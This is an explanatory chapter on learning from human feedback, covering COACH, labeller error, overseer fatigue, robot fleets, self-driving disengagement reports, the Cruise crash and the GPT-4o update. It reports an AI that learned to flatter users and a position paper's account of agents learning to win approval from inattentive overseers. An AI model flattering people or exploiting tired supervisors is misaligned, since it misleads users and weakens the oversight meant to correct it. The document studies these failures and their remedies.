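A person paying full attention may still rate the same action differently on different days. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, the worker set a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and 50 (praise and treats).

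The dog's behaviour was scripted. In its first two runs it was "bad" (straight across the green), "alright" (a detour) or "good" (the shortest permitted route). In the third run, every dog took the detour. The ratings of the first step of that run were:

| First two runs | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

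People rewarded the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. An ordinary reward model assigns a step only one value. If half its training data came from a bad dog and half from a good one, the two averages would nearly cancel, at −0.5, and the model would learn that the detour doesn't matter.

MacGlashan and colleagues suggest reading a rating as an advantage, meaning how much better the action is than what the agent usually does. If crossing the green is worth 0 points, the detour 6 and the best route 10, the detour has an advantage of +6 for a bad dog, 0 for an alright one and −4 for a good one. Their algorithm, COACH, uses the rating *f* to change the policy's parameters θ directly:

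Δθ = α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here α is the learning rate, and the last term is the direction that makes action *a* more probable in state *s*. Positive ratings make the action more likely, and negative ratings make it less likely. COACH also accounts for people responding 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late. The test robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so a rating applies to a decision made 6 to 24 steps earlier. The robot learned five behaviours this way.

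The advantage explains only part of the experiment, because it predicts a rating near zero for the alright dog, which received the lowest average rating. Perhaps the workers were annoyed that two rounds of training had achieved nothing. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, later found that COACH can learn poor behaviour even when ratings do follow the advantage, and proved that a modified version converges.

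This problem affects comparisons less than scores. If a person judges both clips against the same expectation, the expectation cancels out, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the two clips' values. It doesn't cancel when a person answers a question like "Is this clip safe?" or decides whether to take over, so those judgments can shift as the agent improves. In continual feedback, each label's date and the agent's version are therefore worth recording.

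### Are people noisily rational?

The Bradley-Terry formula is a special case of the assumption that people choose an option with probability proportional to exp(βR), where R is the option's value to them and β is how reliably they choose. These probabilities form a Boltzmann distribution. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that the assumption is too simple in three ways. Feedback is personal, because an expert and a novice can judge different things. It depends on context, as when a doctor checks a machine's advice more carefully than someone using a phone does. It also changes over time, as people learn about the agent or get tired.

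They also criticise the scripted teachers in the B-Pref benchmark because the teachers' programmed labelling mistakes draw on neither data from people nor research on cognitive biases. Their own paper lists research questions but reports no experiment, and they concede that realistic models of people would probably make learning harder. Earlier attempts to learn people's biases from data had mixed results.

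How much the assumption matters depends on the kind of error. If labellers pick the worse clip at random in 20% of comparisons, the reward model underestimates the difference between the clips but still ranks them correctly, and more labels make it more certain of that ranking. But if a danger is hard to see and 60% of labellers prefer the clip that contains it, more labels make the model more certain of the wrong ranking. This may be why agents trained on human labels often do well on average, but their average performance is weak evidence of how they handle hazards that people consistently misjudge.

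Disagreement between labellers gives a rough measure of random error. If every comparison has a right answer and two people each err independently with probability *e*, they disagree in 2e(1 − e) of cases. DROPJ's two labellers disagreed on 2% of the comparisons that involved safety and 23% of the rest, which would mean individual error rates of about 1% and 13%. The 1% rate is far below the 15% at which the car became unsafe. Labellers often disagree more when they compare written answers from language models. OpenAI reported in 2022 that the labellers who trained its InstructGPT model agreed about 73% of the time, which corresponds to an error rate of 16%.

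The calculation misses errors that both people make, and it treats differences of taste as errors. If 60% of households want a fast robot and 40% want a gentle one, the pooled answers look exactly like those of one person who slightly prefers speed. The reward model learns to score the fast robot 0.4 points higher, and every household gets the fast robot. Collecting more answers won't help unless the system also records who gave them.

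### Does supervising make people worse at it?

In the August 2026 position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They discuss language-model agents that carry out computer tasks and ask their users for approval. Users receive more requests than they can examine, so they start approving without reading. They also do less of the work themselves and gradually lose the skill needed to judge it. If developers then train on the approvals, the agent learns to produce whatever tired people accept, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim.

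Robots can have the same problem without any approval button. In TIDE, for example, an inattentive operator's silence enters the training data as consent.

The paper answers three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for someone to read, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. They partly agree with the second objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but point out that a tired person won't read those either. The last objection is that better-aligned agents won't need supervision. Mitchell and colleagues reply that training on human preferences can't guarantee this if people prefer the answers that make them less critical.

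The reply about adaptation has the weakest support. Much of the evidence for lasting loss of skill comes from other kinds of automation, users' own accounts and early research, such as a study of brain activity during essay writing. The paper reports no study that follows the same supervisors for months and measures how many errors they catch. The full feedback loop, in which tired supervisors' approvals make the agent worse, is also a prediction. There is much better evidence for the narrower claim that people miss more errors when errors are rare.

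Their practical proposals don't depend on how this dispute ends. They include breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without the agent, and "canaries", known errors planted to see whether the supervisor catches them. A world model could easily supply canaries for people who review imagined rollouts. Estimating a reviewer's miss rate would take quite a few, since someone who misses 2 of 20 may have a true miss rate anywhere between 1% and 32%. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such checks are also a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse.

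### Robot fleets that learn at work

In a fleet, one person's correction can change the behavior of many robots. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained a single policy on 16 two-armed robots with eight tasks, from restocking shelves to brewing tea. Operators stepped in when they thought it necessary, and both their actions and the robots' own went into a shared store. Four hours of operation produced about 60 robot-hours of experience, on top of 652 hours recorded beforehand, including 188 in which people deliberately explored ways to fail.

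The system has no world model. It learns to estimate how likely each action is to lead to success, and shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimates, but nothing in it predicts the next state. The average scores were:

| Method | All eight tasks | Four long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| RECAP | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Learning while Deploying, before the fleet stage | 0.88 | 0.79 |
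| Learning while Deploying, after it | 0.95 | 0.91 |

HG-DAgger, which also used takeovers, scored lower than plain imitation at making tea (0.60 against 0.64). Wang and colleagues suspect that inconsistent corrections caused this. On long tasks, a step that needed a second try earned half a point, so a score of 0.91 doesn't mean that 91% of attempts succeeded.

The results don't include how often people intervened, so they can't show whether the robots came to need less help. They also don't count collisions or damage, and the study lists its lack of any explicit treatment of safety as a limitation. The central computer sent out a new policy every 50 training steps, and in a separate eight-hour run a new policy typically reached a robot in 38 seconds. The published procedure doesn't include a test of each new policy before robots receive it, so a bad update could reach all 16 robots in about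 a minute.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) uses less human help on a larger fleet of up to 96 robots. Experts demonstrate and correct at the start. After that, people only mark each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene. When an attempt fails, the system takes up to three seconds of recording from shortly before the end, finds similar moments in successful attempts by any robot in the fleet, and trains more often on what those robots did. It also does not use a world model.

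Success rates on five tasks reached 93.3% to 99.2%, in 120 trials per task on two robots that had supplied no training data. For phone packaging, the rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. These tests are much larger than most in the field, but even one failure in 120 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 4%. The labels again record only whether the task succeeded.

### What California's disengagement reports count

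A trial can compare a supervised robot with an unsupervised one. Records from ordinary use show that failures happen and how people respond to them, but rarely show what would have happened without the response.

California has long required companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report disengagements every year. A disengagement occurs when the autonomous mode switches off because the technology has failed, or because the test driver has to take over for safety. Disengagement rates are as ambiguous as other takeover rates. The company judges whether safety required the takeover, and a firm that tells its drivers to step in early will look worse than one that tells them to wait. Miles on quiet roads also count the same as miles downtown. The reports cover testing, so they leave out commercial trips without a driver.

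Disengagement rates can be misleading as a safety ranking. For the year to November 2022, Cruise, then owned by General Motors, reported nine disengagements in 863,111 miles, or one per 96,000 miles, while Waymo reported about one per 17,000. Despite its much lower rate, Cruise had its driverless permits suspended by California eleven months later.

Simulation can help estimate what would have happened without a supervisor. In 2020 Waymo published an analysis of 6.1 million miles of driving in Arizona, nearly all with a safety driver. Its cars had been in 18 collisions or minor contacts. Waymo also replayed the takeovers in a simulator and concluded that 29 more would have occurred if the drivers hadn't stepped in. This method measures what supervision prevented much better than a count of takeovers does, but it relies on the simulator's predictions of how the car and everyone around it would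 have behaved.

### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres at up to 12 kilometres per hour.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's data. They published their findings in January 2024. The software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so it pulled the car over. A camera had recorded the woman's legs, but the software failed to track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known about the collision and would not have driven on without checking.

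The car misperceived its current situation; as far as the findings show, the fault was not in a learned forecast. Even a planner with a perfect transition model would have made the same mistake given the same information, because pulling over is harmless when nobody is under the car. No one was inside to take over.

The disengagement reports were unlikely to reveal the problem. When Cruise recalled 950 cars that November, it estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, the chance of such a crash in the 863,111 miles covered by its report was 8%.

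Human feedback about the crash also failed at first, which shows that records of failures can be incomplete if the people who file them leave things out. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, but that the company did not clearly tell regulators. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards officials. In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

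### Remote helpers and learned simulators

Driverless cars still get help from remote workers. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, said in 2023 that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. Waymo says its assistants answer questions from the car, which remains in control and can reject their advice. In February 2026 it told a US senator that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. That ratio doesn't measure how often the cars request help or how often the advice is wrong.

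The companies are more open about simulators. In December 2025, Waymo described a learned critic that searches its driving records for poor behaviour and then helps produce better training examples. Its Waymo World Model, announced in February 2026, generates camera and laser-sensor data for situations the cars have rarely or never encountered, and engineers can change the car's actions to see what would happen. In October 2025, Tesla described a neural simulator that tests new driving software against old recordings and creates dangerous variations of them.

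Takeovers would be valuable training data for such a simulator because each one marks a moment when someone expected trouble. These public descriptions don't include the share of training data that comes from takeovers or remote assistance, or a comparison of simulators trained with and without that data. People outside the companies therefore don't know whether human corrections have made the companies' world models more accurate.

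### A language model that learned to flatter

The clearest public record of user feedback making a deployed system worse concerns a chatbot with no body and no separate world model for planning. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Users soon noticed that it praised poor ideas and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

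OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, and the new reward weakened the influence of the main reward, which had limited flattery. Although each rating may have been sincere, together the ratings taught the model to please the person asking, as one would expect from Lang and colleagues' analysis of evaluators with a limited view.

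OpenAI's checks did not stop the flattering model from being released. Results looked good on the standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and went ahead because users in the trial seemed to like the model. Complaints after release led to a correction within days. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, so we can't tell from its account how flattering the model would have been without the ratings.
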